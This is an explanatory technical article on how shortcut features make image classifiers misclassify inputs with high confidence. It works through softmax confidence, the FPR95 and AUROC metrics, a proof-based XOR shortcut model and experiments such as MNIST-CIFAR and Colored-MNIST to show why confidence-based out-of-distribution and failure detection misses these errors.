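# How shortcut features and class-conditional bias limit out-of-distribution detection on confidently misclassified inputs

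## Confidence, misclassification and out-of-distribution inputs

An image classifier assigns each picture to one of a fixed list of classes and produces a confidence between 0 and 1, which engineers often use to decide whether to trust the answer. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection uses this confidence, or other numbers computed from the same network, to flag inputs unlike the training data for a person to review. It works to the extent that the network gives lower confidence to unfamiliar inputs, and to inputs it misclassifies, than to those it classifies correctly. This is usually the case, but shortcuts can cause exceptions. A shortcut is a cue, such as a grassy background, that appears with the correct label in most training pictures but doesn't make the label correct. When a picture contains a cue associated with the wrong class, the network may misclassify it with high confidence.

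### From raw scores to a decision

The last layer of a classifier computes one raw score, or logit, for each class. The softmax function turns the logits z_1 to z_K into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

p_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_K))

Suppose the classes are cat, dog and horse, and the logits for a picture are 4, 2 and 1. Their exponentials are roughly 54.6, 7.4 and 2.7, and dividing each by their sum, 64.7, gives probabilities of about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. The largest, 0.84, is the maximum softmax probability (MSP), which is what "confidence" normally means. If the picture shows a dog, the true-class probability, p_y, is 0.11. We can compute confidence for any input, but to find p_y we need the correct label, which we have for training pictures but not for new ones.

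Because the exponential grows so fast, a small change in a logit can change the confidence a lot. Raising the cat logit from 4 to 5, for example, raises the confidence to 0.94. The probabilities must also add up to one over the classes in the training data. Given a picture of an aeroplane, the network still has to divide a total probability of one among cat, dog and horse, and the shares need not be equal.

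The simplest detector adds a threshold. It accepts a prediction whose confidence reaches the threshold and rejects the rest, which leaves four possible outcomes.

| | Confident (at or above the threshold) | Unsure (below the threshold) |
|---|---|---|
| **Correct** | Accepted, as it should be | Rejected needlessly |
| **Wrong** | Confident error: accepted without warning | Caught |

A confident error is an input that the network misclassifies with a confidence as high as that of its correct predictions. Images from classes outside the training set are always misclassified, because none of the available labels is correct. Raising the confidence threshold rejects some errors, but it also rejects correct predictions. If an error and a correct prediction have the same confidence, any threshold that rejects one also rejects the other.

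### FPR95 and AUROC

Researchers mostly evaluate OOD detectors with two metrics, both of which treat in-distribution inputs as the positive class. FPR95 is the false positive rate at a true positive rate of 95%. *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection From a Human-Centric Perspective* (2022) defines it using counts of accepted and rejected inputs, as the share of OOD inputs accepted when the threshold is set to accept 95% of in-distribution inputs. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, covers all thresholds, and random guessing scores 0.5. The benchmark suite *OpenOOD* (2022) describes AUROC more simply as the probability that an in-distribution example gets a higher score than an OOD one.

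Suppose twenty in-distribution pictures have confidences of 0.52, 0.64, 0.78, 0.85, 0.93 (four pictures) and 0.99 (twelve pictures), and five OOD pictures have confidences of 0.40, 0.58, 0.70, 0.88 and 0.97. A threshold of 0.64 accepts nineteen of the twenty in-distribution pictures (95%) and three of the five OOD pictures, so FPR95 is 60%. AUROC is the fraction of the 20 × 5 = 100 pairs in which the in-distribution picture scores higher. From the lowest-scoring OOD picture to the highest, the number of in-distribution pictures that score higher is 20, 19, 18, 16 and 12. These add up to 85, so AUROC is 0.85.

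FPR95 and AUROC can change separately because, as *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023) points out, FPR95 describes one threshold and AUROC does not depend on any. If the score of the in-distribution picture at 0.64 drops to 0.45, the threshold has to fall to 0.52 and FPR95 rises to 80%, while AUROC falls only to 0.84. If the score of the OOD picture at 0.97 rises to 0.995, FPR95 stays at 60% because that picture was already above the threshold, but AUROC falls to 0.73.

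The same arithmetic applies to failure detection, which means ranking a model's correct predictions above its wrong ones. Correct predictions replace the in-distribution inputs, and wrong predictions replace the OOD inputs.

### Softmax confidence as a baseline

Using softmax confidence for both purposes goes back to *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* by Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016). They trained ordinary classifiers on images, text and speech and used only the largest softmax probability as the confidence score. The AUROC for telling correct predictions from incorrect ones was 97% on MNIST (handwritten digits), 93% on CIFAR-10 and 87% on CIFAR-100 (small colour photographs in ten and a hundred classes, respectively). Results were similar for OOD inputs. The CIFAR-10 classifier separated its test images from photographs of scenes with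 an AUROC of 95%.

The classifiers' confidence was far too high. Wrong answers on MNIST had a mean confidence of 86%, and the digit classifier gave random noise 91%. Detection still worked because correct predictions usually scored even higher. It worked less well when out-of-distribution inputs resembled familiar ones. For a part-of-speech tagger for newspaper text, AUROC against weblog text was 61%, and mean confidence on the weblogs was 93%. Hendrycks and Gimpel therefore wrote only that correct examples "tend to" have greater maximum probabilities than wrong and out-of-distribution ones. This tendency concerns averages over a test set, so a whole group of inputs that share a cause of error can still go against it.

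Ten years on, softmax confidence is still competitive as an OOD score, but it still misses inputs that a model misclassifies with high confidence. *Generative Cross-Entropy* (2026) reports AUROCs of 86% to 87% for CIFAR-10 models against CIFAR-100, and of 87% to 94% against SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. In some runs with cross-entropy, the standard training loss, the models labelled house numbers with high confidence, although no CIFAR-10 class resembles a digit. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025), Li, Lu and colleagues tested 14 models trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in a thousand classes. The average FPR95 of confidence and similar scores was over 60%, so most OOD inputs were accepted as in-distribution.

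Softmax confidence may fail to separate OOD inputs from in-distribution ones because it measures doubt about which label to choose, not whether any label applies. A network that separates cars from trucks may confidently call a dog a truck if the dog shares features that the network uses to identify trucks. Conversely, ImageNet pictures that show several labelled objects are in-distribution but get low confidence, and the AUROC for telling them from OOD pictures was only about 0.6.

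### Three tasks under one name

*A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes three causes of wrong predictions. Some errors occur on inputs just like the training data. Others occur under a covariate shift, where the picture has changed but still belongs to a known class, such as a blurred dog or a dog of a breed absent from training. The rest occur under a new-class shift, where no known label fits the input, so every prediction is wrong.

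How a detector should treat the blurred dog depends on the detector's task. A detector of shifted inputs should flag it. Under the "full-spectrum" scheme in *OpenOOD v1.5*, a detector should accept it along with ordinary dogs and flag only new classes. A failure detector should accept it if the network answered "dog" and reject it if the network answered "cat". A method that works well for one task may not work well for another. *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection* (2026) cites several studies in which techniques built for OOD detection generally fell short at failure detection.

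Jaeger and colleagues argue that the field should evaluate the detection of all types of classifier failure together. The stated purpose of most papers on OOD detection is to catch a classifier's errors, but they score the detector on whether a picture comes from outside the training distribution (an outlier label) instead of whether the prediction is wrong (a failure label). Jaeger and colleagues give the example of a classifier for apes and bears that is shown familiar animals, apes of unfamiliar breeds, a meerkat and a house number. If it confidently calls a familiar bear an ape, the picture still counts as an inlier, so the benchmark rewards a detector for accepting it even though the prediction is wrong.

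They also object to using AUROC as the only measure of failure detection. A method that damages the classifier can score well on it, because a worse classifier may make extra mistakes that are easy to spot. They prefer AURC (the area under the risk–coverage curve), which is the error rate among accepted predictions, averaged over all thresholds, so both better ranking and better accuracy improve it. The two measures can rank methods differently. On CIFAR-100, ConfidNet, which trains an extra module to estimate p_y, reached an AUROC of 88.9%, against 87.5% for softmax confidence averaged over many passes with random units switched off. But the averaged softmax had the better AURC, 67.0 against 72.7 (in thousandths, lower is better), because the averaging had also made the classifier more accurate.

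Across six datasets and many kinds of shift, none of the published methods beat plain softmax confidence overall. The specialised OOD methods did best mainly on new classes from very different datasets. Softmax also had an unintended handicap, because many high confidences round to exactly 1 at the usual 32-bit precision and therefore tie. For one large network on CIFAR-10, switching to 64 bits raised the failure-detection AUROC from 85.9% to 94.9%.

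*From Misclassifications to Outliers* (Li, Sha and colleagues, 2026) proposes two scores, each with its own threshold, one for whether the input is in-distribution and one for whether the label is right. It counts accepting an OOD input and accepting a misclassified input as the same kind of failure. Li, Sha and colleagues kept softmax confidence for the second score and tried a range of OOD methods for the first. On CIFAR-100, the best F1, which combines precision and recall, rose from 57.0 to 59.2 when the OOD inputs came from very different datasets, but only from 67.4 to 67.7 when they came from similar ones. Part of the gain is automatic, because F1 is calculated using the best pair of thresholds on the evaluation data, and a pair can always do at least as well as a single threshold.

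### Shortcuts, and the examples that contradict them

*Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) gives an everyday example of a shortcut. A commercial tagging service labelled a cow in an alpine pasture "Cow" with a confidence of 0.99. For a cow on a beach, its top five tags were "no person", "water", "beach", "outdoors" and "seashore", all at 0.97 or above. These tags describe the scene fairly well but omit the cow. The paper also reports a controlled test with wildlife cameras, in which a classifier's error rate was 19% at camera sites in the training data and 41% at new sites. Cropping the pictures to the animal reduced these rates to 8% and 20%. The error rate was still more than twice as high at new sites, so scenery is probably not the only cause.

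For a cow classifier, grass is a shortcut feature, also called a spurious feature. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines this as a feature that helps on test data of the same kind as the training data but fails on data that differ systematically. The core feature is the property that makes the label correct, here the shape of the cow. Ordinary testing, which uses data of the same kind as the training data, cannot show whether a network relies on the shortcut or the core feature. Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to separate stars from moons, with the stars always at the top right or bottom left. It did well on new pictures with the same layout but no better than chance once the positions changed. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) reports that networks also tend to learn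 the shortcut faster than the core feature.

Shortcuts may affect confidence as well as the label. Among the pictures with the most misleading confidence scores, Jaeger and colleagues found two raccoons that were labelled correctly but with low confidence, although their faces were clearly visible. They suspected that the network was relying on something in the background. A fox inside an artificial frame also got a low score, and on another dataset a classifier rated a dog in front of water as unlikely. These interpretations of single pictures were not tested by experiment. Confidence was also needlessly low for the raccoons and the fox, which places them in the upper right cell of the table. A background that supports a wrong answer should instead raise confidence.

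The standard terms for such cases come from work such as *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020). Majority examples are the training examples on which the shortcut agrees with the label, and minority examples are those on which it disagrees. For example, a training set might have 500 photographs of cows, 95% of them on grass, and 500 of camels, 95% of them on sand. The 50 exceptions are the minority examples, so the minority share, λ, is 0.05.

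A classifier that used only the background would be right on 95% of these photographs. If its probabilities matched the frequencies in the data, it would predict "cow" with a confidence of 0.95 for every picture with grass, whether the animal was a cow or a camel. For a camel on grass, p_y would be 0.05. Since all its predictions would have the same confidence, its AUROC for failure detection would be exactly 0.5. It would also label a sheep in a meadow "cow" with a confidence of 0.95, so an OOD detector based on confidence could not distinguish the sheep from the in-distribution photographs. Real networks use several cues, so this is a limiting case. When a cue is tied to only one class, as when cows always stand on grass but camels appear on any background, the errors tend to be predictions of that class, which is one form of class-conditional bias.

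Confidence also matters during training. Reweighting multiplies each example's training loss by a weight, such as the inverse of its group's share of the data, as in the experiments of Sagawa and colleagues. A gate is a rule that admits, blocks or scales an example's influence on training according to the model's own output on it. If a model misclassifies a camel on grass as a cow with the same confidence it has when it correctly classifies a cow on grass, neither a gate nor a detector that relies on confidence alone can distinguish the two cases.

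## A small network that learns a shortcut before the real rule

The cow-and-camel classifier that used only the background was a thought experiment. It is hard to prove that training a large image network would produce such a classifier, because the gradients are too complicated to analyse. LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, chose a task and a network simple enough for a proof. They show that when exceptions to the shortcut are rare enough, training leads the network to predict from the shortcut alone. Their results also determine the size of the network's output on the examples it gets wrong, so we can calculate its confidence in those errors.

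### The task and the network

An input is a list of d numbers, x_1 to x_d, each either +1 or −1. The label y is +1 if x_1 and x_2 differ and −1 if they are equal. This exclusive-or (XOR) rule, y = −x_1x_2, is the core feature. The shortcut is x_3, which equals y with probability 1 − λ and −y otherwise. The remaining numbers are random noise.

| x_1 | x_2 | Label y | x_3 in majority examples | x_3 in minority examples |
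|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | −1 | +1 | +1 | −1 |
| −1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | −1 |
| +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | +1 |
| −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | +1 |

The XOR rule gives the right label for every input, but it is harder to learn than the shortcut. Neither x_1 nor x_2 alone predicts the label better than chance, so the network has to combine them. The shortcut feature, x_3, gives the right label 90% of the time on its own when λ = 0.1.

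The network has one hidden layer of p neurons. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of the inputs, w·x, and passes it on if it is positive; otherwise it outputs zero. (This is the ReLU function, and a neuron is "active" on an input when its sum is positive.) The network multiplies each neuron's result by an output weight a and averages over the neurons:

f(x) = (1/p) × the sum over neurons of a · max(0, w·x)

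The sign of f(x) is the predicted label. The sigmoid function ψ(u) = 1/(1 + e^−u) turns f(x) into a probability, as softmax does for two classes with logits f and 0. The margin, γ = y·f(x), is positive when the prediction is right and negative when it is wrong. The true-class probability p_y is ψ(γ), while the confidence is ψ(|γ|), which does not depend on the sign of γ.

This network can represent either rule. Two neurons are enough for the shortcut, since max(0, x_3) − max(0, −x_3) = x_3. XOR needs at least four, which respond to x_1 − x_2, x_1 + x_2 and their negatives.

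Training uses stochastic gradient descent (SGD) and starts from small random weights with scale θ. Each step draws a fresh batch of examples and moves every weight in the direction that lowers the average loss, by an amount proportional to the learning rate η. Because the examples are always new, the network cannot get the exceptions right by memorising them.

### Why the shortcut has a head start

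When a neuron is active on an example, that example pushes the neuron's input weights by

2(1 − p_y) · y · a · x

The factor 1 − p_y is the probability the network gives to the wrong label, so examples it already classifies well have little influence. At the start of training, the output is close to zero and p_y is about one half for every example, so all examples have about equal influence.

A majority example pushes the shortcut weight, w_3, by +a, because y and x_3 have the same sign, and a minority example pushes it by −a. A neuron is active on about half of all inputs, so the average push is a(1 − 2λ)/2, which is 0.4a for λ = 0.1.

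The push towards XOR is much weaker because most of it cancels. Flipping the signs of both x_1 and x_2 leaves the label unchanged, so if the neuron is active on both the original and the flipped input, their pushes on w_1 and w_2 are equal and opposite. A net push remains only when the flip switches the neuron on or off. At the start, each weight is roughly θ/√d and the weighted sum of the noise is roughly θ, so this happens in only about one case in √d. The average push is therefore smaller by a factor on the order of √d, which is 10 when d = 100 and 100 when d = 10,000.

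The shortcut does not yet slow the learning of the core feature. LaBonte and Muthukumar show that the weights for both features begin to grow exponentially at comparable rates, but the shortcut gets a far larger initial contribution.

### The phases of training

LaBonte and Muthukumar divide the training into a very short Phase Ia, a short Phase Ib and a long Phase II.

In Phase Ia, each neuron's shortcut weight w_3 takes on the sign of its output weight a. The push on w_3 is a(½ − λ), which is upward when a is positive and downward when a is negative. In about half of the neurons, w_3 starts with the wrong sign, shrinks to zero and then grows with the opposite sign. The sign change takes few steps because w_3 starts at about θ/√d and moves by about ηθ per step. The bound is of order √(log d)/(η√d) steps.

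In Phase Ib the shortcut weight grows exponentially. Once a and w_3 have the same sign, growth in either one speeds up the growth of the other. After on the order of (log log d)/η steps, w_3 is far larger than the neuron's other weights. Each neuron is then active when x_3 has the same sign as its output weight. The network predicts the sign of x_3 for nearly every input, so it is right on the majority examples and wrong on the minority ones.

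Phase II lasts for most of training. The shortcut weight keeps growing, but more and more slowly, and the weights for the core feature stay close to their starting size. In a simulation with 100 inputs, ten neurons and λ = 0.1, the weights went through the same phases.

### Why the core feature stalls

Majority examples also follow the XOR rule, so the network could in principle learn it from them. But the factor 1 − p_y shrinks as their margin grows, from 0.5 at a margin of zero to 0.1 at 2.2 and 0.01 at 4.6. The shortcut classifies the majority examples correctly, which removes most of their influence on every weight, including those on x_1 and x_2.

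*Gradient Starvation* (2020) described this effect in a two-dimensional task with a network of 500 hidden units. The network normally used both horizontal and vertical position to separate the classes, but it used only horizontal position when a slight shift of the points made that sufficient.

Minority examples, by contrast, produce large gradients, because the network gives their true labels a low probability and 1 − p_y is close to one. These gradients reduce the shortcut weight. The network still learns little about XOR from minority examples at this stage, because they are rare and the cancellation from the start of training is now almost complete. Since x_3 determines whether a neuron is active, changing the signs of x_1 and x_2 almost never switches it on or off. Two minority examples that differ only in those signs therefore change the core weights by almost equal amounts in opposite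 directions.

The remainder comes from the slight difference between their values of p_y. This difference shrinks exponentially as the margins grow in size, because the sigmoid is flat at both ends. LaBonte and Muthukumar prove that the core weights grow by at most a power of log d during Phase II, which leaves them much smaller than the shortcut weight.

The shortcut weight slows down for a simpler reason. Let γ̄ be the typical size of the margin. Majority examples push the weight up with a total force of (1 − λ)(1 − ψ(γ̄)), and minority examples push it down with λψ(γ̄). The difference is

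1 − λ − ψ(γ̄)

At γ̄ = 0 this is ½ − λ, as before, and it falls as the margin grows.

### Theorem 3.2 and its conditions

The main theorem concerns large d and requires the minority share to shrink faster than 1/log d as d grows. It also has technical conditions, for a large enough constant C:

- The learning rate lies between (log d)/d^C and 1/log³ d.
- The number of neurons lies between log⁵ d and d^C.
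- The starting scale θ lies between d^(−C/2) and 1/log^(5C) d.
- Each batch contains many more than d·log⁶ d/θ² examples.

Under these conditions, with probability at least 1 − d^(−C), the trained network's accuracy is at least 1 − d^(−C) on majority examples and at most d^(−C) on minority examples. As d grows, these accuracies approach 100% and 0%. Training takes on the order of (log d)/η steps when the starting weights are very small, and fewer by a factor of log log d when they are larger.

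In *SGD Finds then Tunes Features in Two-Layer Neural Networks*, Glasgow (2023) proved that without a shortcut, this kind of network learns XOR from about d examples, multiplied by a power of log d. With the larger starting weights, LaBonte and Muthukumar's network trains on about as many examples, apart from logarithmic factors, but gets nearly every minority example wrong. The failure is therefore due to the shortcut rather than a shortage of data. Their theorem describes the network only after a specific number of steps, so it doesn't establish whether longer training would help.

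The condition on λ is needed only in Phase II. The proof follows the margin until it is of the order of log log d, where the upward push from the majority has fallen to roughly 1/log d. The shortcut weight is still growing at that point only if the downward push from the minority, which is about λ, is smaller than the upward push. The condition sets only how fast λ must shrink as d increases, so the value of 1/log d at a given d, such as 0.22 at d = 100, isn't a cut-off for λ.

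A theorem in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) seems to conflict with LaBonte and Muthukumar's result. Under the theorem, minibatch SGD favours core features and gradient descent on the full dataset favours shortcuts. The two results may be compatible. LaBonte and Muthukumar also use minibatches, but theirs are so large that chance differences between batches hardly affect the gradient, so their training resembles full-batch gradient descent. The theorem also assumes that the network contains separate subnetworks for different features.

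### Equal and opposite margins

The proof for Phase II relies on the margin being close to +γ̄ on majority examples and close to −γ̄ on minority examples, for nearly all inputs. For detection, it matters more that these margins are about the same size than how accurate the network is on each group.

A majority and a minority example that both have x_3 = +1 activate the same neurons, and because w_3 dominates the other weights, the network's output is almost the same on both, at about +γ̄. The majority example has label +1 and the minority example has label −1, so their margins have opposite signs. Inputs with x_3 = −1 activate the other neurons, which produce an output of about −γ̄. The two outputs have about the same magnitude because the neurons divide almost evenly between positive and negative output weights and their shortcut weights grow in the same way.

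Confidence depends only on the size of the margin, so it is nearly the same for correct and incorrect predictions. This follows directly from what LaBonte and Muthukumar prove for small λ, although they state their results in terms of margins and accuracies and do not discuss confidence. Under the theorem's conditions, γ̄ also increases without limit as d grows, though very slowly, so the confidence of the errors approaches 1.

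### How confident the errors are

For a fixed λ, we can work out the confidence from Lemma 5.1 of the same paper. The lemma describes an idealised version of Phase II with a single representative neuron and no minor terms. If the neuron has not learned the core feature at all, its shortcut weight settles where the upward and downward pushes balance:

1 − λ − ψ(γ*) = 0, so ψ(γ*) = 1 − λ and γ* = log((1 − λ)/λ)

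The lemma gives the margin γ*, from which we can derive the confidence. The output is +γ* or −γ*, depending on x_3, and the confidence is ψ(γ*) in both cases. A model that uses only the shortcut therefore has a confidence of 1 − λ on every input, including those it misclassifies.

| | λ = 0.1 | λ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Margin on majority examples | +2.20 | +4.60 |
| Margin on minority examples | −2.20 | −4.60 |
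| Confidence on both groups | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| p_y on majority examples | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| p_y on minority examples | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Accuracy on majority examples | 100% | 100% |
| Accuracy on minority examples | 0% | 0% |
| Overall accuracy | 90% | 99% |

Reducing the minority share from 0.1 to 0.01 makes errors ten times rarer but raises their confidence from 0.90 to 0.99.

The background-only classifier for cows and camels also gave every prediction the same confidence, but there we assumed that the probabilities matched the frequencies in the data. Here they match because the gradients balance. For λ = 0.1, nine majority examples, each pushing with strength 0.1, exactly offset one minority example pushing with strength 0.9.

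Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, had reached the same value without following the training. They asked which classifier has the lowest loss among those that use only the shortcut, and found that its output has the size log((1 − λ)/λ). (In their notation λ is the majority share, so the fraction is the other way up.)

A standard check of confidence would not reveal the problem, because this model is perfectly calibrated on data like its training data. In a calibrated model, predictions with a confidence of 0.90, for example, are right 90% of the time. We can see the errors only by separating majority from minority examples or, where the labels are known, by looking at p_y.

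### When the core feature catches up

Theorem 3.2 does not apply if λ stays constant as d grows, and the simulations turn out differently. LaBonte and Muthukumar trained networks with 100 inputs and ten neurons, both without a shortcut and with several values of λ. When λ was large enough, several neurons began to learn XOR around step 500, and the core feature could overtake the shortcut. The shortcut weights rose and then fell exponentially but did not disappear. The neurons split into one group for the core feature and another for the shortcut, and the core group was larger when λ was larger.

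In networks with 50 neurons, the average margin on minority examples was strongly negative for small λ. It rose for larger λ, and the network eventually classified both groups perfectly. "Equal and opposite" margins, and the confidence of 1 − λ that follows from them, therefore describe a network that has not yet learned the core feature. These simulations are illustrative and have no error bars.

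Lemma 5.1 also estimates how long this takes. With the shortcut at equilibrium, the core weight of the idealised neuron grows exponentially at the rate 2λ(1 − λ)γ*, which is about 0.40 for λ = 0.1 and 0.09 for λ = 0.01. With a starting value of 0.001 and a learning rate of 0.05, as in the simulations, the core weight overtakes the shortcut after about 370 steps for λ = 0.1 and 1,690 for λ = 0.01. The delay depends strongly on λ, but these figures are not forecasts for a whole network.

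The formula also fails as λ approaches one half. The shortcut then becomes useless and XOR should be easy to learn, as Glasgow proved, but the predicted growth rate falls to zero. This happens because the lemma makes the simplifying assumption that the neuron's output weight equals its shortcut weight, so without a shortcut the neuron cannot learn anything.

Qiu and colleagues show that once part of the network has learned the shortcut as well as possible, the gradient for the core feature is 4λ(1 − λ) times what it would be without a shortcut, which is 36% for λ = 0.1 and 4% for λ = 0.01. They also ran experiments with other rules on lists of +1s and −1s, using networks of 100 neurons. As the shortcut got stronger, the time needed to learn the core feature barely changed up to a certain point, then rose sharply. Even when the shortcut was right 99% of the time, the network eventually learned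 the core feature perfectly.

The shortcut usually remained in the network afterwards. When majority examples made up 90% of the data, the neurons that had learned the shortcut kept encoding it, but at about 60% it faded as the core feature replaced it. Qiu and colleagues explain this with a model in which the core feature contributes γ_c to the margin and the shortcut contributes γ_s. The margin is γ_c + γ_s on majority examples and γ_c − γ_s on minority examples. As long as γ_c is limited, the loss is lowest with some reliance on the shortcut (γ_s > 0).

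We can use the same model to see how confidence changes as the network learns the core feature. The table below assumes λ = 0.1 and uses the γ_s that minimises the loss for each γ_c. The numbers are calculated from the formula, not measured.

| Core contribution γ_c | Shortcut contribution γ_s | Confidence on majority examples | Confidence on minority examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.20 | 0.90 (right) | 0.90 (wrong) |
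| 0.70 | 1.72 | 0.92 (right) | 0.73 (wrong) |
| 1.42 | 1.42 | 0.94 (right) | 0.50 (undecided) |

Even partial learning of the core feature lowers the network's confidence in its errors well before it corrects them. At γ_c = 0.70, the network still misclassifies every minority example, but flagging predictions with confidence below 0.8 would catch all of these errors. Confidence is useless for finding them only while the core feature contributes almost nothing. The length of this period also matters for methods such as Just Train Twice, which uses the mistakes of a briefly trained model to identify minority examples.

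### What the toy setting leaves out

The theorem covers networks with a single hidden layer, inputs made of +1s and −1s, and one shortcut competing with one core feature. LaBonte and Muthukumar note that practical tasks may involve many shortcuts and core features, and that extending the proof to deeper networks would be difficult. The two features occupy separate parts of each input, whereas a network that classifies photographs must first extract both the animal and the background from the same pixels.

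The phases may also overlap more than they do in this example. Qiu and colleagues used "staircase" rules, which a network can learn piece by piece and which they consider closer to real data. With these rules, the network learned the shortcut and the core feature at the same time.

Every possible input in this task has a correct label, so no input is out-of-distribution in the sense of belonging to a new class. We can imagine one by setting x_1 and x_2 to zero, which removes the core feature and leaves the shortcut. As with the sheep in the meadow, a network that relies only on the shortcut would still give a label with a confidence of about 1 − λ. Neither paper tests this extrapolation.

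This example also has no class-conditional bias. The shortcut equals +1 in one class exactly as often as it equals −1 in the other, so the errors are split equally between the classes. A cue that appears in only one class would break this symmetry.

Finally, the theorem assumes that every batch consists of new examples. Image classifiers usually train on the same pictures many times and can memorise the exceptions, so the theorem's phase lengths do not apply to these classifiers. Determining how long their shortcuts last requires experiments.

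## How long shortcuts last in image classifiers

Some image classifiers keep using a shortcut they learned early until training ends, and others replace it with the core feature. A few learn the core feature first and then switch to a shortcut. The outcome depends largely on whether the training images include exceptions to the shortcut and on how much harder the core feature is to learn.

### Digits stacked on photographs

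*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) describes an extreme case of a persistent shortcut. Each image in its MNIST-CIFAR dataset has a handwritten digit above a small colour photograph. One class combines a zero with a car, and the other combines a one with a truck. Either half is enough to label all 50,000 training images correctly, but telling a zero from a one is much easier than telling a car from a truck, so the digit acts as the shortcut.

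To find out which half of the image a trained network used, they replaced one half of each test image with the same half of a randomly chosen image. Replacing the digits reduced the network's accuracy to chance. Replacing the photographs didn't reduce its accuracy and barely changed its logits. The network is therefore about as confident on a zero above a truck as on a zero above a car, even though the zero and the truck indicate different classes.

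The result was the same for several architectures and optimisers. Ensembles did not help, because averaging the predictions of several networks cannot help if every network uses only the digit. Adversarial training, which uses images altered to fool the network, did not help either. Yunis (2026), summarising this work in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, reports that larger networks and standard regularisation also failed. A ten-class version in *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data* (2024) paired each digit with one kind of photograph during training and mixed the pairs at random for testing. The predictions matched the digit about 99% of the time, so they can have matched the photograph only about 10% of the time.

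MNIST-CIFAR contains no minority examples (λ = 0). A network that uses only the digit can bring the training loss arbitrarily close to zero, so it has no remaining errors that using the photograph would correct. But minority examples alone may not be enough to make a network use the harder feature. In artificial data with 50 input values, Shah and colleagues found that networks relied only on a simple feature that could classify at most 95% of examples correctly, even though each of the harder features could classify all of them correctly.

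Yunis re-examined MNIST-CIFAR to test whether a network could contain information about the photograph without using it. After ordinary training, a four-layer network still predicted from the digit alone. Exchanging the digits of the two classes produced errors on nearly 100% of images, while exchanging the photographs changed almost nothing. Yunis then retrained the network repeatedly, each time blocking the three strongest directions in every weight matrix from the previous rounds. In later rounds, exchanging the photographs produced errors on at least 60% of images, so the network had begun to use them.

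Yunis also trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes a network's internal activations as input, to tell cars from trucks. The probe was 65% accurate on networks from early rounds and 69% accurate on networks from late rounds, compared with 50% for guessing. Yunis warns that both figures are probably too high because the probe was nearly as large as the network. Even an untrained network's activations contain some information about its input, so 65% is weak evidence that ordinary training teaches a network anything about the photograph. There is much stronger evidence that the network's predictions ignore the photograph.

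### Coloured digits

In Colored-MNIST, the task is to tell the digits 0–4 from 5–9. The digit's shape is the core feature, and its colour, red or green, is the shortcut. In the experiments in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, a network learned colour rapidly at the start of training, but shape became dominant later.

The paper measures shortcut bias with pairs of pictures. Some pairs have the same colour but digits from different classes, and a network that relies on colour gives both pictures the same label. Other pairs have different colours but digits from the same class, and such a network gives them different labels. Shortcut bias is the average rate of these two mistakes. It is 0 for a network that uses only shape and 1 for one that uses only colour.

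Adding random noise to the pictures increased the bias, although the noise carried no information about the label. One plausible reason is that noise obscures the digit's outline, but a network can still detect the colour by averaging over many pixels. Smaller batches, which make each training step more random, reduced the bias, consistent with the paper's theorem on minibatch training.

The colour shortcut faded in this experiment, but the digit shortcut in MNIST-CIFAR did not. Colored-MNIST normally includes some images whose colour doesn't match their label (5% in one version), and a digit's shape is also much easier to learn than the difference between a car and a truck.

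### Why the shortcut comes first

Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, explain the order of learning with the neural tangent kernel (NTK). This is a function that measures how much a training step on one input changes the network's output on another. In a very wide network, the kernel stays almost constant during training. The output then splits into separate patterns, called eigenfunctions, that the network learns at different speeds. If a pattern has eigenvalue κ, the learning rate is η and the loss is the squared error, the fraction of the pattern still to be learned after time t is

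exp(−ηκt)

Suppose one pattern has an eigenvalue ten times as large as another. When the network has learned 99% of the faster pattern, it has learned only 37% of the slower one.

Lim and colleagues calculated the eigenvalues for a linear network and clustered data. A pattern has a larger eigenvalue when it lines up with a cluster that contains more of the data. Majority examples form the largest clusters, so the network learns the shortcut first. In a small nonlinear network, the patterns with the largest eigenvalues also corresponded to shortcuts, such as a patch in the corner of a digit image or the background behind a bird.

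The XOR network in the previous section learned its shortcut first because the updates towards the core feature initially cancelled out. In the kernel analysis, a feature can have a head start simply by being common, even without such cancellation.

### Why cross-entropy keeps the shortcut

A head start does not explain why a network fails to switch later, especially if the core feature alone could reduce the training loss to zero. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, studied this problem with a linear classifier. Each input has 300 numbers:

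- The shortcut is 10z, where z agrees with the label y (+1 or −1) in 90% of training examples.
- The core feature is y itself, so it is always right.
- The other 298 numbers are random noise.

After 50,000 passes through 1,000 training examples, the classifier classified all of them correctly, with a loss of about 10⁻⁹. On new examples, its accuracy was about 90% for the majority but only about 30% for the minority, so it was still relying on the shortcut. It had fit the minority training examples by memorising their noise.

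Puli and colleagues trace this to a known property of cross-entropy. Once a linear classifier gets every training example right, scaling up its weights always reduces the loss. As the weights grow, gradient descent turns them towards the max-margin solution, meaning the weights with the smallest sum of squares that still give every training example a margin of at least 1.

The core feature needs a weight of 1 to produce this margin, so the sum of squares is 1. The shortcut is ten times larger and needs a weight of only 0.1, so its sum of squares is 0.01. The shortcut gives majority examples a margin of +1 but minority examples a margin of −1, and the classifier must use the noise to correct the minority examples.

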